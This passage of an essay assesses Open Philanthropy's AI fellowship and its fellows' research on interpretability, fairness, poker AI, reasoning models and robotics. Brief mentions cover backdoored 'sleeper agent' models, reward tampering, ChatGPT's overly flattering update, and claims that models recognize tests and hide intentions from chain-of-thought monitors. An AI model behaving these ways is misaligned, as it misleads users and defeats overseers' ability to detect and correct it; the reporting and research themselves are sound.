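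A developer whose language model behaves badly would also want to know which training documents caused the behavior. The original method requires training a model thousands of times. Ilyas's team could do this with small classifiers, training 40,000 a day on one machine with eight processors, but nobody can do it with a large language model. In *MAGIC* (2025), Ilyas and Logan Engstrom instead calculated how a small change in the weight of each training example would carry through the training process. They tested this on image classifiers and small language models. Estimating the effect of data on the largest language models remains much harder.

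### Finding the part of an image that matters

Ruth Fong, a 2018 fellow, worked on attribution, the problem of finding which parts of an input are responsible for a model's output. Her earlier method searched for a small, smooth region of a photo that kept the model's score high when everything else was blurred. The result depended on how the researcher weighted the score, the region's size and its smoothness against one another.

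Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) removed this arbitrary choice in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. They fixed the size of the region, say at 10 percent of the photo, and searched for the region of that size with the highest score. They repeated the search for several sizes and kept the smallest region that scored at least as high as the whole photo. In one photo of a porcupine, that region covered about 15 percent of the image.

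This also let them study how a model combines evidence. In 98.45 percent of the photos they tested, a larger region never scored lower than a smaller one, up to the size at which the region matched the full photo, so the model they studied seems to add up evidence fairly steadily.

They compared their method with others using the "pointing game", which checks whether the most important point in an explanation falls on the object named by the label. With one network, their method scored 88.0 percent on a standard set of photos, and the popular method Grad-CAM scored 86.6 percent. With another network, their method scored 88.9 percent and Grad-CAM scored 90.4 percent. Always pointing at the center of the photo scored 69.6 percent, so high scores on this test are easier to get than they appear.

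The pointing game also has a flaw that matters for safety. It rewards explanations for pointing where a person would look. If a model recognizes a boat by the water around it, a correct explanation would point to the water and count as a miss.

Fong and colleagues also ran a more useful check, which Julius Adebayo and others had proposed in 2018, before Adebayo became a fellow. They gradually replaced the model's learned weights with random ones. An explanation that hardly changes when this is done cannot be describing what the model learned. Several popular methods fail this check, but the explanations from Fong and colleagues' method changed a lot.

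The paper came out in October 2019, seventeen months after Fong's award. In it, she thanks Open Philanthropy for its support. She did the work as a contractor at Facebook's AI lab, so Open Philanthropy was not the paper's only backer.

### Can explanations reveal a flaw nobody expects?

Adebayo later tested explanations in a more demanding way. Models often rely on spurious signals, which predict the right answer in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. For instance, a model might seem to detect arthritis in x-rays while actually relying on a tag that shows which hospital took them. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked whether an engineer who did not suspect the tag could discover the problem from explanations of the model's answers.

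The researchers planted the flaws themselves, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. In one experiment, a model had to estimate a person's age group from a hand x-ray. The researchers added a hospital tag to every pre-puberty training image. After training, they added the tag to images that the model had put in other age groups. If the model switched its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85 percent of the time, they counted it as flawed. For other models, they used a striped pattern or a blurred background instead of the tag. They also trained models without these flaws, which ignored all three signals.

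They tested three kinds of explanation. Heat maps highlight the important parts of an image. Concept methods measure how much an answer depends on an idea the user chooses, such as stripes. Other methods list the training examples that influenced an answer most. When the researchers knew what to look for, heat maps and concept methods could usually detect the tag and the stripes, but both did poorly on the blur. Heat maps also highlighted the tag in models that were not using it, which could lead an engineer to reject a good model.

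The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds. Some had been warned about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median answer on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
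| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group that saw concepts rejected the flawed model, and only after a warning. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods are ineffective for finding unknown flaws. That is a little too strong for the heat maps and concepts, since people who saw them were less enthusiastic about the flawed model than about the sound one. But an engineer who feels neutral about a dangerous model may still approve it.

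*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and reached a more optimistic conclusion, that some explanations may detect unknown signals. It came out in November 2022 and discusses Adebayo's test, so a version of his paper must have been public before the December version on the preprint server. Adebayo gave MIT as his affiliation, so the research very probably dates from the award period.

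This work is relevant to alignment because the worst flaws in an advanced system may be ones its developers have not imagined. The 2025 study of hidden objectives that Johannes Treutlein helped lead used much the same design on a language model. Most of its teams found the planted flaw. They did much better than Adebayo's participants, but they were experts with more time and better tools. The similarity does not prove that Adebayo's paper influenced the later study. Adebayo himself moved into language models by co-founding Guide Labs, a company that designs them to be interpretable from the start.

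### Estimating what users value

Smitha Milli's work on recommendation systems is the closest in this group to reward learning. Social media companies usually choose posts by predicting what users will click on or reply to. But people also reply to posts that make them angry, so a system that maximizes replies may show them posts they would rather not see.

*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treated value as hidden, so that a company must infer it from behavior. The method required at least one action with a clear meaning, called an anchor. For Twitter, the researchers chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users never value a post when they press it.

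They also needed to know how users behave when they value something, so they compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed none of the random notifications were valuable and half of the chosen ones were. Suppose users open 10 percent of the random notifications and 25 percent of the chosen ones. The chosen notifications are equal parts valuable and worthless, so 25 percent is the average of the rates for the two kinds. The rate for worthless ones is 10 percent, so the rate for valuable ones must be 2 × 25 − 10 = 40 percent.

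The researchers used these assumptions and a diagram of which actions depend on which others to calculate the probability that a user valued a notification, given what the user did. They applied the method to three days of data from millions of users. The estimated probability was 65 percent if the user clicked, 77 percent if they watched a video, and 93 percent if they replied.

These numbers depend heavily on the diagram. In an earlier version, a click lowered the probability of value from an assumed 50 percent to 32 percent. The researchers realized that people often open a notification before deciding they want to see fewer like it, and the results became sensible once they added this link. The correction is reasonable, but they also used the sensible results as evidence that the method works. Asking users directly what they valued would have been a stronger test, which the researchers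 recommend as a next step.

The paper came out in August 2020, fifteen months after Milli's award. She did the research as an intern at Twitter and did not mention Open Philanthropy in the acknowledgements, so the fellowship probably deserves little credit for the paper.

Developers of language models have since run into the same problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that had made it too flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal, which can favor agreeable answers. The episode did not involve Milli's method, but it suggests that her question was a good one.

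### Replacing an old dataset

When Open Philanthropy announced Frances Ding's award in 2020, it said she wanted machine learning to be reliable and to have "positive, equitable social impacts". *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) examined UCI Adult, a dataset that more than 300 papers on fairness had used. The dataset contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

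The $50,000 income threshold makes accuracy misleading for some groups. About 24 percent of Americans earned more than that in 1994, but only about 12 percent of Black Americans and 11 percent of women did, so a model can be accurate for these groups by predicting a low income for almost everyone in them. A standard model was 85 percent accurate overall, 91.4 percent for Black people and 92.7 percent for women. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the model favored these groups. Ding and colleagues rebuilt the dataset from the original survey and found that the size of the unfairness, and the accuracy lost by correcting it, changed substantially with the threshold.

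They then released much larger datasets from newer surveys, covering income, employment, health insurance, commuting and moving house in every state. These let them test whether a correction that works in one place also works in another. One correction aims for demographic parity, which requires a model to predict a high income for the same share of each racial group. Across the country, it reduced the gap between white and Black people from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3, while accuracy fell from 81.7 to 79.2 percent. But a model that achieved parity in one state often failed to achieve it in another. Parity was much more stable over time, at least between 2014 and 2018.

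The researchers also found that more data did not remove disparities. Among people who earned over $50,000, a model trained on the 1994 data correctly identified 58.0 percent of white people and 46.5 percent of Black people, a gap of 11.5 points. For a model trained on about 1.6 million records from 2018, the gap was 14.8 points. The comparison is hard to interpret because $50,000 was worth much less in 2018, and the researchers found that gaps depend on the income threshold.

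The paper appeared in August 2021 and acknowledges the fellowship. Researchers have since used its data to study language models. In *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores* (2024), Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner turned the survey records into written questions and found that models trained to follow instructions were overconfident in their predictions about people. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still cites the paper, though a citation is weaker evidence of influence than use of the data.

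The finding about states is the most relevant to alignment, because the model stopped meeting a simple intention when it was applied to a new population, though people wouldn't describe an income predictor as having aims of its own.

### Who does AI serve?

Pratyusha Kalluri, another member of the 2019 class, argued in *Don't ask if artificial intelligence is good or fair* that researchers mostly try to give accurate information to decision makers and do very little for the people whom the data describe (Kalluri, 2020). She wanted those people to be able to investigate, contest and even dismantle AI systems. Nature published the essay in July 2020 and quoted a passage in which she wrote that "an indifferent field serves the powerful". She thought that words like "fair" and "good" are so broad that people can apply them to almost any system, so researchers should ask how a system shifts power.

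She later looked for evidence of this in computer vision, the branch of AI that analyzes images and video. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) linked more than 19,000 papers from a leading conference to more than 23,000 patents that cited them. Among papers cited in at least one patent, the share cited in a surveillance patent rose from 50 percent in the 1990s to 79 percent in the 2010s. The number of papers cited in surveillance patents grew more than fivefold.

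The team also read 100 papers and 100 patents closely. About 90 percent of them described extracting data about people, and 68 percent dealt specifically with human bodies or body parts, such as faces. Only 1 percent were exclusively about something nonhuman.

The close reading is stronger evidence than the patent count. The researchers classified a patent as surveillance if it contained at least one word from a list, but patents often mention possible uses that nobody develops. A patent can also cite a paper without depending on it. The counts are good evidence that computer vision is useful for surveillance and that inventors increasingly say so, but they don't measure how much surveillance the research caused.

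Kalluri won the award in the second year of her PhD, so the standard five years of support would have ended in 2022. She was still at Stanford when the study came out in September 2023, but the fellowship may no longer have been paying her. Nature published a version of the study in 2025. According to a summary in Nature Asia (2025), the United States and China produced far more of the papers behind surveillance patents than other countries did.

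Language models have made the subject more pressing. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance* (2026), the security researcher Bruce Schneier pointed out that a new generation of camera systems lets people ask an AI questions about video footage in ordinary language. Police no longer need an engineer to build a detector for each kind of behavior they want to find.

A surveillance system that does what the police want can count as aligned under Open Philanthropy's definition, so Kalluri's work belongs to the part of AI safety that deals with misuse.

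### Does this research count as work on alignment?

The case for counting this work as AI safety research starts from Open Philanthropy's assumption that developers would build advanced AI with methods already in common use. If so, weaknesses in today's systems are likely to appear in later ones, and researchers can start work on them now. Attacks that fooled Go programs and language models as well as image classifiers have supported this argument so far. Open Philanthropy's page also listed reliability and interpretability as example research areas, so Raghunathan and Fong were working on topics it had invited.

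The argument against counting robustness research as alignment research is that alignment concerns what a system is trying to do. Fixing a classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat reveals little about how to give a more capable system the right goals. Many of the technical solutions also depend on features of small image models, such as limits on pixel changes or the ability to train 300,000 copies. Methods for testing claims about safety have transferred best. Researchers learned to design attacks for each defense, and to plant a flaw and then check whether anyone could find it.

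Fairness research is harder to classify. Someone worried mainly about catastrophe could say that unfair income predictions are a real but separate problem, with its own researchers and funders. Kalluri might reply that a definition based on designers' intentions leaves out the people a system affects, however advanced the system is. Technical results are unlikely to settle this disagreement, because it is mostly about which harms matter and who should decide.

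Even if the research is relevant to alignment, it may not have needed safety money. Companies and other funders supported several of these projects. Raghunathan had a Google fellowship, Ding had one from the National Science Foundation, Fong worked at Facebook and Milli worked at Twitter. Adebayo's paper discusses a similar assessment of heat maps that another group published in 2021, though that group had not studied flaws that users did not expect.

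One reply is that outside support for a project does not make a fellow's contribution replaceable. A student with a secure stipend can choose an internship for its research question, and a few researchers who care about long-term risks might steer a popular topic in a more useful direction. Adebayo's focus on unknown flaws is a plausible example. The argument is much weaker for the work on unlabeled data, where several groups had the same idea within weeks of each other. A funder that wanted more research on neglected problems would gain little by paying for such a result, even if it later proved useful for alignment.

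## What did fellows contribute to more capable AI?

Several fellows are best known for work that made AI more capable. Noam Brown, of the 2018 class, built a program that beat professionals at six-player poker, and he later helped create OpenAI's reasoning models. Others worked on planning and robot control, and three founded AI companies. Most of these fellows had other backers, and some had their most important ideas before Open Philanthropy chose them.

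### Six-player poker

In July 2019, fourteen months after Brown's award, he and his adviser, Tuomas Sandholm, described Pluribus, the first program to beat top professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em (Brown and Sandholm, 2019). Brown's earlier program, Libratus, played against one opponent at a time.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program can aim for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. A player who follows one will not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. With more players, this guarantee disappears. Suppose several people each pick a spot on a ring and want to be as far from one another as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, so people who choose separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore dropped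 the theoretical target and tried to beat good players instead.

Pluribus learned by playing against copies of itself, starting with random moves. After each practice hand, it calculated how much more a player would have won with each other available action, and added the difference to a running total for that action, called its regret. It then chose actions with higher regret more often. In the simplest version of this method, a player with regrets of 30 for calling, 10 for raising and zero for folding would call 75 percent of the time and raise 25 percent.

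The early rounds are misleading because all the players are playing badly. For the first part of training, Brown and Sandholm gave each round a weight equal to its number, so that after 100 rounds the first one counted for 1 part in 5,050 instead of 1 in 100. They also grouped similar hands and considered at most 14 bet sizes at a time. This produced a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. Computing it took eight days on a single server and would have cost about $144 at cloud computing prices.

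Pluribus mostly followed the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds. After that, it searched for a better strategy for its current situation. A chess program can do this by looking a few moves ahead and estimating the value of each position, but in poker the value of a position depends on how predictable a player is. In rock-paper-scissors, always choosing rock does as well as any other strategy against an opponent who plays at random, but it loses once the opponent notices and switches to paper. Pluribus therefore assumed that each player could choose among four strategies beyond the point where its search stopped: the blueprint, or versions of it that folded, called or raised more often. It also worked out what it would do with every hand it might hold before acting on its real one, so its bets revealed little about its cards.

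Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against thirteen professionals, five at a time. It won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand, or $4.80 if the big blind is $100. Even after a correction for luck, the standard error was 25 thousandths, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from just below zero to about 97. In a second experiment, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was better than the professionals, but they don't show precisely how much better.

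The paper credits the National Science Foundation and the Army Research Office for funding, and Facebook for paying the players, but does not mention Open Philanthropy.

### A more general method

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi, searched ahead during both learning and play, while Pluribus searched only during play. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, July 2020) introduced ReBeL, which searched during both learning and play in games with hidden information.

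They did this by replacing hidden cards with shared beliefs. In a simple example, two players each have one card from a deck of 52, but neither can look at it. Each player announces how likely they would be to fold, call or raise with each possible card, and a referee who can see the cards acts for them. Everyone can then calculate the probability that each player holds each card, which gives 104 numbers in total. This game is strategically the same as the original, but neither player has private information. A program can learn the value of each set of probabilities much as AlphaZero learns the value of a board position.

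During training, ReBeL solved a small part of the game, using a neural network to estimate what would happen afterwards. It added the solution to the network's training data, moved to a later point in the game and repeated the process. A real opponent's strategy is unknown, but Brown and his co-authors proved that ReBeL could still play close to an equilibrium on average if it based its beliefs on a randomly chosen step of its own search.

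ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading specialist in two-player poker, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with an uncertainty of 69. Libratus had beaten a group of four professionals, including Kim, by 147. But against an older poker program, ReBeL won by only 9, while Libratus had won by 63, so ReBeL was not clearly the stronger player. The advance was that ReBeL needed far less built-in knowledge of poker, and the same method worked for the bluffing game Liar's Dice. It used much more computing power than Pluribus, with up to 128 machines, each with eight graphics processors, generating training data. The mathematical guarantees apply only to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

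ReBeL may not count as an award-period paper. Carnegie Mellon University described Brown as finishing his doctorate in July 2019, and a year later the ReBeL paper listed only Facebook as his affiliation.

### From poker to reasoning models

Brown connected his poker research to OpenAI's reasoning models in the slides for a Stanford lecture (Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*). For years, research groups had competed at poker by building bigger models. His team's bot lost to professionals in 2015, but Libratus, which planned during play, won in 2017. AlphaGo Zero also needed search to become superhuman at Go. Language models were using less than a cent's worth of computing on a typical answer, and Brown asked whether there was a general way for them to benefit from more.

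One existing method was to generate many answers and choose the most common one. This raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, on a mathematics test from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, but the score stopped improving before the number of answers reached 100. OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in 2024, to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Brown reported in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* that o1 kept improving with more computing, both in training and when answering.

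OpenAI lists Brown as one of 21 "foundational contributors" to o1, and lists Adam Lerer, who worked with him on ReBeL, in a larger group of contributors. Brown was later one of three researchers behind OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The Olympiad model worked on its answers for hours, compared with seconds for o1.

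By September 2026 Brown was working on systems of many cooperating agents. Patel interviewed him (*Noam Brown*, 2026) a week after OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brown said that multiple agents can finish sooner than one agent thinking for longer, though they use computing less efficiently. According to Xu Chao's summary of the interview for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Brown gave the multi-agent design at most 10 percent of the credit for the proof and the underlying model the rest.

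Reasoning models are probably the most important advance in AI that any fellow has worked on, but it is hard to credit or blame the fellowship much for them. Brown had learned how much planning mattered in poker by 2017, before the fellowship had its first class, and he worked on o1 at OpenAI with a large team.

### Planning and robot control

Michael Janner's best-known paper falls more clearly within the award period. He won the fellowship in 2018, shortly before starting at Berkeley, and posted *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* with three co-authors in May 2022.

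A planning program usually learns to predict what each action will do, then searches for a sequence of actions with a good predicted result. This often goes wrong because the search exploits errors in the predictions. Janner and his co-authors combined the two steps with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. They added random noise to recorded sequences of situations and actions, then trained the model to remove it. To make a plan, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in stages until a plausible sequence appears. A second model, which predicts reward, steers each stage towards sequences with high predicted reward.

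The user can also set the first and last situations and let the model fill in the middle, as an image editor fills in a missing part of a photo. The model can therefore plan for a new goal without more training. The method did very well at finding routes through mazes, and on standard tests of simulated walking and running it did about as well as the best earlier methods. Its main drawback was that it was slow, because every plan takes many rounds of noise removal.

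Siddharth Karamcheti, of the 2019 class, was one of three joint lead authors of *OpenVLA* (2024), which presented an open model for controlling robots. The model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl" and produces a movement for the robot's arm. The team started with a language model that could also process images and trained it on about 970,000 demonstrations from many kinds of robot. They divided each part of a movement, such as how far to turn the gripper, into 256 steps, so the model could output movements the way it outputs words.

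OpenVLA, a model with seven billion parameters, had a success rate 16.5 percentage points higher across 29 tasks than RT-2-X, a closed Google DeepMind model with 55 billion. It came out in June 2024, around when five years of support for a student who started in 2019 would have ended. The team released the model and its training code, which helps outsiders study how such systems fail but also helps anyone trying to build better ones.

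### The companies

Three fellows founded companies within about a year and a half of their awards.

| Company | Founder | Award | Company founded | Main business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere | Aidan Gomez | May 2019 | 2019 | Language models for businesses |
| Coactive AI | Cody Coleman | May 2020 | 2021 | Searching and analyzing images and video |
| Foundry | Jared Quincy Davis | April 2021 | 2022 | Computing power for AI developers |

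Cohere, by far the largest of these companies, raised $500 million in August 2025 at a valuation of $6.8 billion. Gomez had co-founders, and he did his most influential research before both the company and the fellowship. As an intern at Google in 2017, he co-wrote *Attention Is All You Need* with seven others. The paper introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all large language models. When Open Philanthropy chose him, he was still a student researcher at Google Brain and led his own research group, FOR.ai.

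Coleman's company grew out of his interests as a student. Open Philanthropy noted in 2020 that he had worked on DAWNBench and MLPerf, which measure how quickly different hardware and software train and run models, and on ways to choose the most useful training data. Coactive raised $30 million in 2024. Foundry announced $80 million in funding the same year and has since renamed itself Mithril. Cheaper computing helps safety researchers too, but companies building more capable models buy far more of it.

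### Did safety money speed up AI?

If fellows brought transformative AI closer, they reduced the time left to prepare for it, and the fellowship may have worsened the problem it was meant to address. This could have happened without anyone misusing the money, because the fellowship's broad mandate allowed capabilities research, and Gomez's and Davis's interest in it was clear from their profiles.

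One reply is that the sums were small. If Brown, Janner, Gomez, Karamcheti, Coleman and Davis each received the average for their class, their fellowships cost about $1.4 million, or 16 percent of the program. Cohere's 2025 fundraising round was more than 350 times as large. Open Philanthropy's own $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 was more than 20 times the six fellowships' total, so it is probably the greater concern for anyone who thinks safety money accelerated AI.

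But the size of a grant is a poor guide to its effect on research. The blueprint for Pluribus took only $144 of computing and two skilled researchers. If a stipend had given a researcher like Brown a few extra years to develop ideas, it could have mattered far more than its cost suggests.

These three fellows could very likely have done similar work without Open Philanthropy, because they had plenty of other support. Brown had a job at Facebook and an adviser with government grants. Gomez was working at Google, and AI Grant, a funder of independent AI projects, lists him as a fellow for research on breaking ciphers with neural networks. Karamcheti had spent a year at Facebook's AI lab before coming to Stanford.

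The same reasoning applies to fellows' alignment research, but less strongly. In 2018, companies and government agencies were eager to pay for better AI, while few funders offered money for alignment. An extra stipend was therefore more likely to change alignment research than research on poker or language models. This makes the fellowship look less harmful, but it also means the money spent on the most sought-after capabilities researchers probably bought very little.

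### Influence on people who later matter

A different defense is that some fellows would become powerful in AI whatever Open Philanthropy did, and that it was better for them to have met people who took the risks seriously. Brown is the best example. In his 2026 lecture, he called current safety evaluations "broken". He argued that companies typically spend less than $100 on computing when testing whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, while a government could easily spend $10 million on getting the model to do it. He wanted evaluators to estimate how a model's abilities would grow with more computing. He also pointed out that nobody can be sure how a system will behave after running for a month without running it for a month.

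Brown thinks expensive experiments can help with safety, because something that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. A company that sees a dangerous ability early has time to prepare for it. This is a reasonable argument for running expensive tests on models, but a weaker one for making them more capable, since the same experiments show developers what to build next.

In the interview with Patel, Brown was more worried about alignment itself. According to Xu, he said that models are getting better at recognizing tests and at controlling the chain of thought people see, and that punishing bad intentions in the chain of thought may teach a model to hide them. He thought monitoring could give researchers time to find a solution but could not replace one. Brown's work on reasoning models was partly useful for safety because it helped give researchers a chain of thought to monitor,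 as Erik Jenner's work shows, though by Brown's own account that benefit is shrinking.

Brown has also helped publicize other people's alignment research. He presented the talk *High-Compute Alignment & Control* (Brown, 2025) for Stephen McAleer, who argued that alignment methods must keep working as companies put more computing into reinforcement learning. The views were McAleer's, so the talk is weak evidence of Brown's own.

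Gomez is more skeptical. He told the Guardian in October 2023, just before the first international AI safety summit, that existential risks deserved study but could distract politicians from more immediate harms such as mass-produced misinformation. The "humanist stance" in his 2019 profile suggests he may never have shared Open Philanthropy's main concern.

These two cases can't show whether the fellowship influenced anyone. Brown made his remarks seven or eight years after his award, while working at a company where researchers see dangerous behavior in models firsthand. He could easily have reached the same views without attending a fellows' retreat.

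## Did the fellowship change what its fellows worked on?

There is no good public evidence that it did. Several fellows became well-known alignment researchers, but Open Philanthropy may have picked students who were already heading that way. A list of their papers can't show whether the fellowship led them to work on problems they would otherwise have left alone.

When Open Philanthropy funded strong students with only a mild interest in alignment, it was betting that the fellowship would influence what they worked on. Most of the fellows known for alignment research already had a clear interest in it when they won the fellowship. A few others took it up later, usually years after the award and around the time they changed jobs.

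### Open Philanthropy's surveys

Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving has published an evaluation of the fellowship. The closest substitutes are two surveys in which staff asked people working on long-term or catastrophic risks what had led them to that work.

About 200 invited people took the first survey in autumn 2020. Staff asked them to name the four things that had most increased the good they expected to do, and whether something else would have had a similar effect. That is the right question for judging influence, but the survey came too early to judge the fellowship, which then had only three classes. Rose estimated in *Introduction & Takeaways* that most of the influences people reported dated from 2015 to 2018. Rose also warned that the survey mainly captured success stories. A fellow who worked on computer vision and never took up alignment would probably not have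 been invited.

Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest-scoring influences on each measure. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own score, partly because respondents may have credited it for other organizations it funded, and partly because it could see who gave each answer.

The second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents. Bergal reported in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that 25 percent named a university group among their top four influences and 20 percent named 80,000 Hours. The fellowship does not appear in her table, where the least common entries have five mentions each. This is only weak evidence against the fellowship's influence, since just 41 people won it and far more have passed through university groups. Fourteen respondents named Open Philanthropy itself, and some of them may have meant the fellowship.

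The surveys do suggest how the fellowship might have influenced people. On one 2020 measure, respondents gave about 30 percent of the credit to direct contact with particular people. Bergal speculates that meeting others at a similar stage often makes people take a career change more seriously. If so, the fellows' retreats may have mattered more than the stipend, though neither set of published results covers the retreats.

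Counting how many fellows now work on safety would not show whether the fellowship changed what they worked on, either. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at 647 people from nine other AI safety and governance programs and estimated that about 80 percent were still in the field. But those programs mostly attract people who want to work on safety, so one would expect a high figure even if the programs had no effect. Clay judged by eye who counted as working on safety, and left open how many would have entered the field anyway.

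### What fellows have written about it

Fellows mostly mention the fellowship to record who paid them. Tan Zhi-Xuan's acknowledgement in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) is one clause in a long list of funders. Mu writes on his website that the fellowship and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported his PhD. Gleave calls himself fortunate to have had the funding and to have belonged to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but he doesn't describe what he would have done without the funding.

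Winners of other awards have described more directly how the awards affected them. Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D'Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, surveyed winners of NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship, which pays for three years of graduate study in science and engineering. One called the fellowship "key in allowing me to choose my own research directions". Another felt isolated because the department did not support the proposed research and winners had no contact with each other. Open Philanthropy's gatherings could have helped a student in that position.

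Acknowledgements are usually brief, so if fellows don't mention the fellowship's influence there, that is only weak evidence that it had none. Glowing accounts also call for some caution, because many fellows still work in a field where Open Philanthropy is a major funder. The most useful testimony would be specific, such as a fellow naming the project they had planned before the award and the person or event that changed their mind.

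### Two fellows who already worked on safety

Dan Hendrycks was already working on safe AI when he won the fellowship in 2020. In 2016 he had proposed a widely used method for detecting unfamiliar inputs. He kept working on safe AI after the award and now directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit.

Hendrycks's case is strong evidence that the fellowship did not bring him to the subject, but it could still have helped him do more. Secure funding lets a student spend longer on a large benchmark and may make it easier to start an organization. He also had an NSF fellowship, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Dan Hendrycks*, so he would have had some of that security anyway.

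The fellowship had even less chance to influence Adam Gleave's research, because he finished his PhD only eight months after Open Philanthropy announced his award. Before the award, he had developed a way to compare learned reward functions and begun the research that led to his attack on KataGo. He had also worked at DeepMind with the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving.

Open Philanthropy may also have influenced Gleave outside the fellowship. It funded the Center for Human-Compatible AI while he was a student there, and it has since funded events run by his nonprofit, FAR.AI. Even if Gleave said that Open Philanthropy had changed his career, it would be hard to tell how much of the change came from the fellowship.

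### Two fellows who moved towards safety later

Dami Choi's topic changed more clearly. When she won the fellowship in 2020, she was interested in making neural networks faster to train, more reliable and easier to interpret. All six papers listed up to that year in *Dami Choi CV* are about training methods. In 2023 she published one paper on training translation models and another on how a developer could prove to an outsider what data a model was trained on. The second is useful for safety because a regulator could use such a proof to check a company's claims. She gave a talk on it at an AI safety group in Edinburgh in August 2023. She spent the first half of 2024 on the Astra Fellowship, a program at the Berkeley research center Constellation, and joined Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

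The timing fits several explanations. Choi's first safety paper came three years after the award, which is slow if the fellowship caused the change but plausible if her interest developed gradually. Her Canadian government scholarship ended in 2023, while she lists the Open Philanthropy award as continuing, so it may have given her time to change direction near the end of her PhD. But one of her advisers, David Duvenaud, co-wrote the 2023 paper and was also moving toward safety. According to MATS's *David Duvenaud*, he spent a sabbatical at Anthropic in 2023–24 leading its alignment evaluations team. Either may have influenced the other. Duvenaud was never a fellow, so a researcher in Choi's position could evidently make this move without the award.

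Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has also funded Constellation, so its money may have helped Choi move into safety research through two programs. Constellation's short program for people changing fields is probably the more direct cause, since the move happened around the same time.

Before winning the fellowship in 2021, Jesse Mu had studied how to explain individual neurons, and he planned to use language to make models easier to interpret. As a fellow, he worked mostly on communication between AI systems and on using language to train them. He also co-wrote *STaR* (2022), a capabilities paper that presents a method for training a language model on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning reaches the right answer. The method resembles the training behind later reasoning models.

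Mu finished his PhD in 2023 and joined Anthropic. The first paper on his list that is plainly about alignment is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which researchers gave language models a hidden harmful behavior and found that standard safety training did not remove it. He probably moved into this kind of research because his new employer paid people to do it. The fellowship could still have made him more willing to take the job, but his papers from the award period contain no evidence of this.

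### How much can a before-and-after comparison show?

Choi and Mu are useful examples because their topics changed, but this makes them a biased sample. Noam Brown and Aidan Gomez, by contrast, moved little towards safety. Language models also improved enormously between 2020 and 2024, and companies hired many more people to make them safe. Some fellows would have joined this field without the fellowship.

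Descriptions of research can also exaggerate a change. Alex Tamkin, a fellow in the 2020 class, seems to have had a fairly steady interest in controlling models, even as the models changed. He won the fellowship while working on unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from data that nobody has labeled. He later published an interpretability method, *Codebook Features*, and co-authored *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which studied whether models that learn minor forms of cheating go on to tamper with their own rewards. The later papers make him look like another fellow who changed direction, but Open Philanthropy's 2020 profile already described him as trying to "understand and guide" models. The Gradient's *Alex Tamkin on Self-Supervised Learning and Large Language Models* (2021) described his research as "understanding, building, and controlling" them. Tamkin now works mainly on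 AI's effects on the economy and society.

Fellows may also have helped each other. Ethan Perez, from the 2020 class, is the last author of *Sleeper Agents*, a position that usually goes to a senior researcher. Gleave's FAR.AI lists *Codebook Features* among its publications. Mu and Tamkin worked together in 2022 on getting models to learn the task a user intends, a problem close to goal misgeneralization. But Mu and Tamkin had the same adviser, and alignment is a small enough field that Perez and Mu could easily have met at Anthropic. These connections would be expected if the fellowship had built a community, but they could also have formed without it.

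### What did the money replace?

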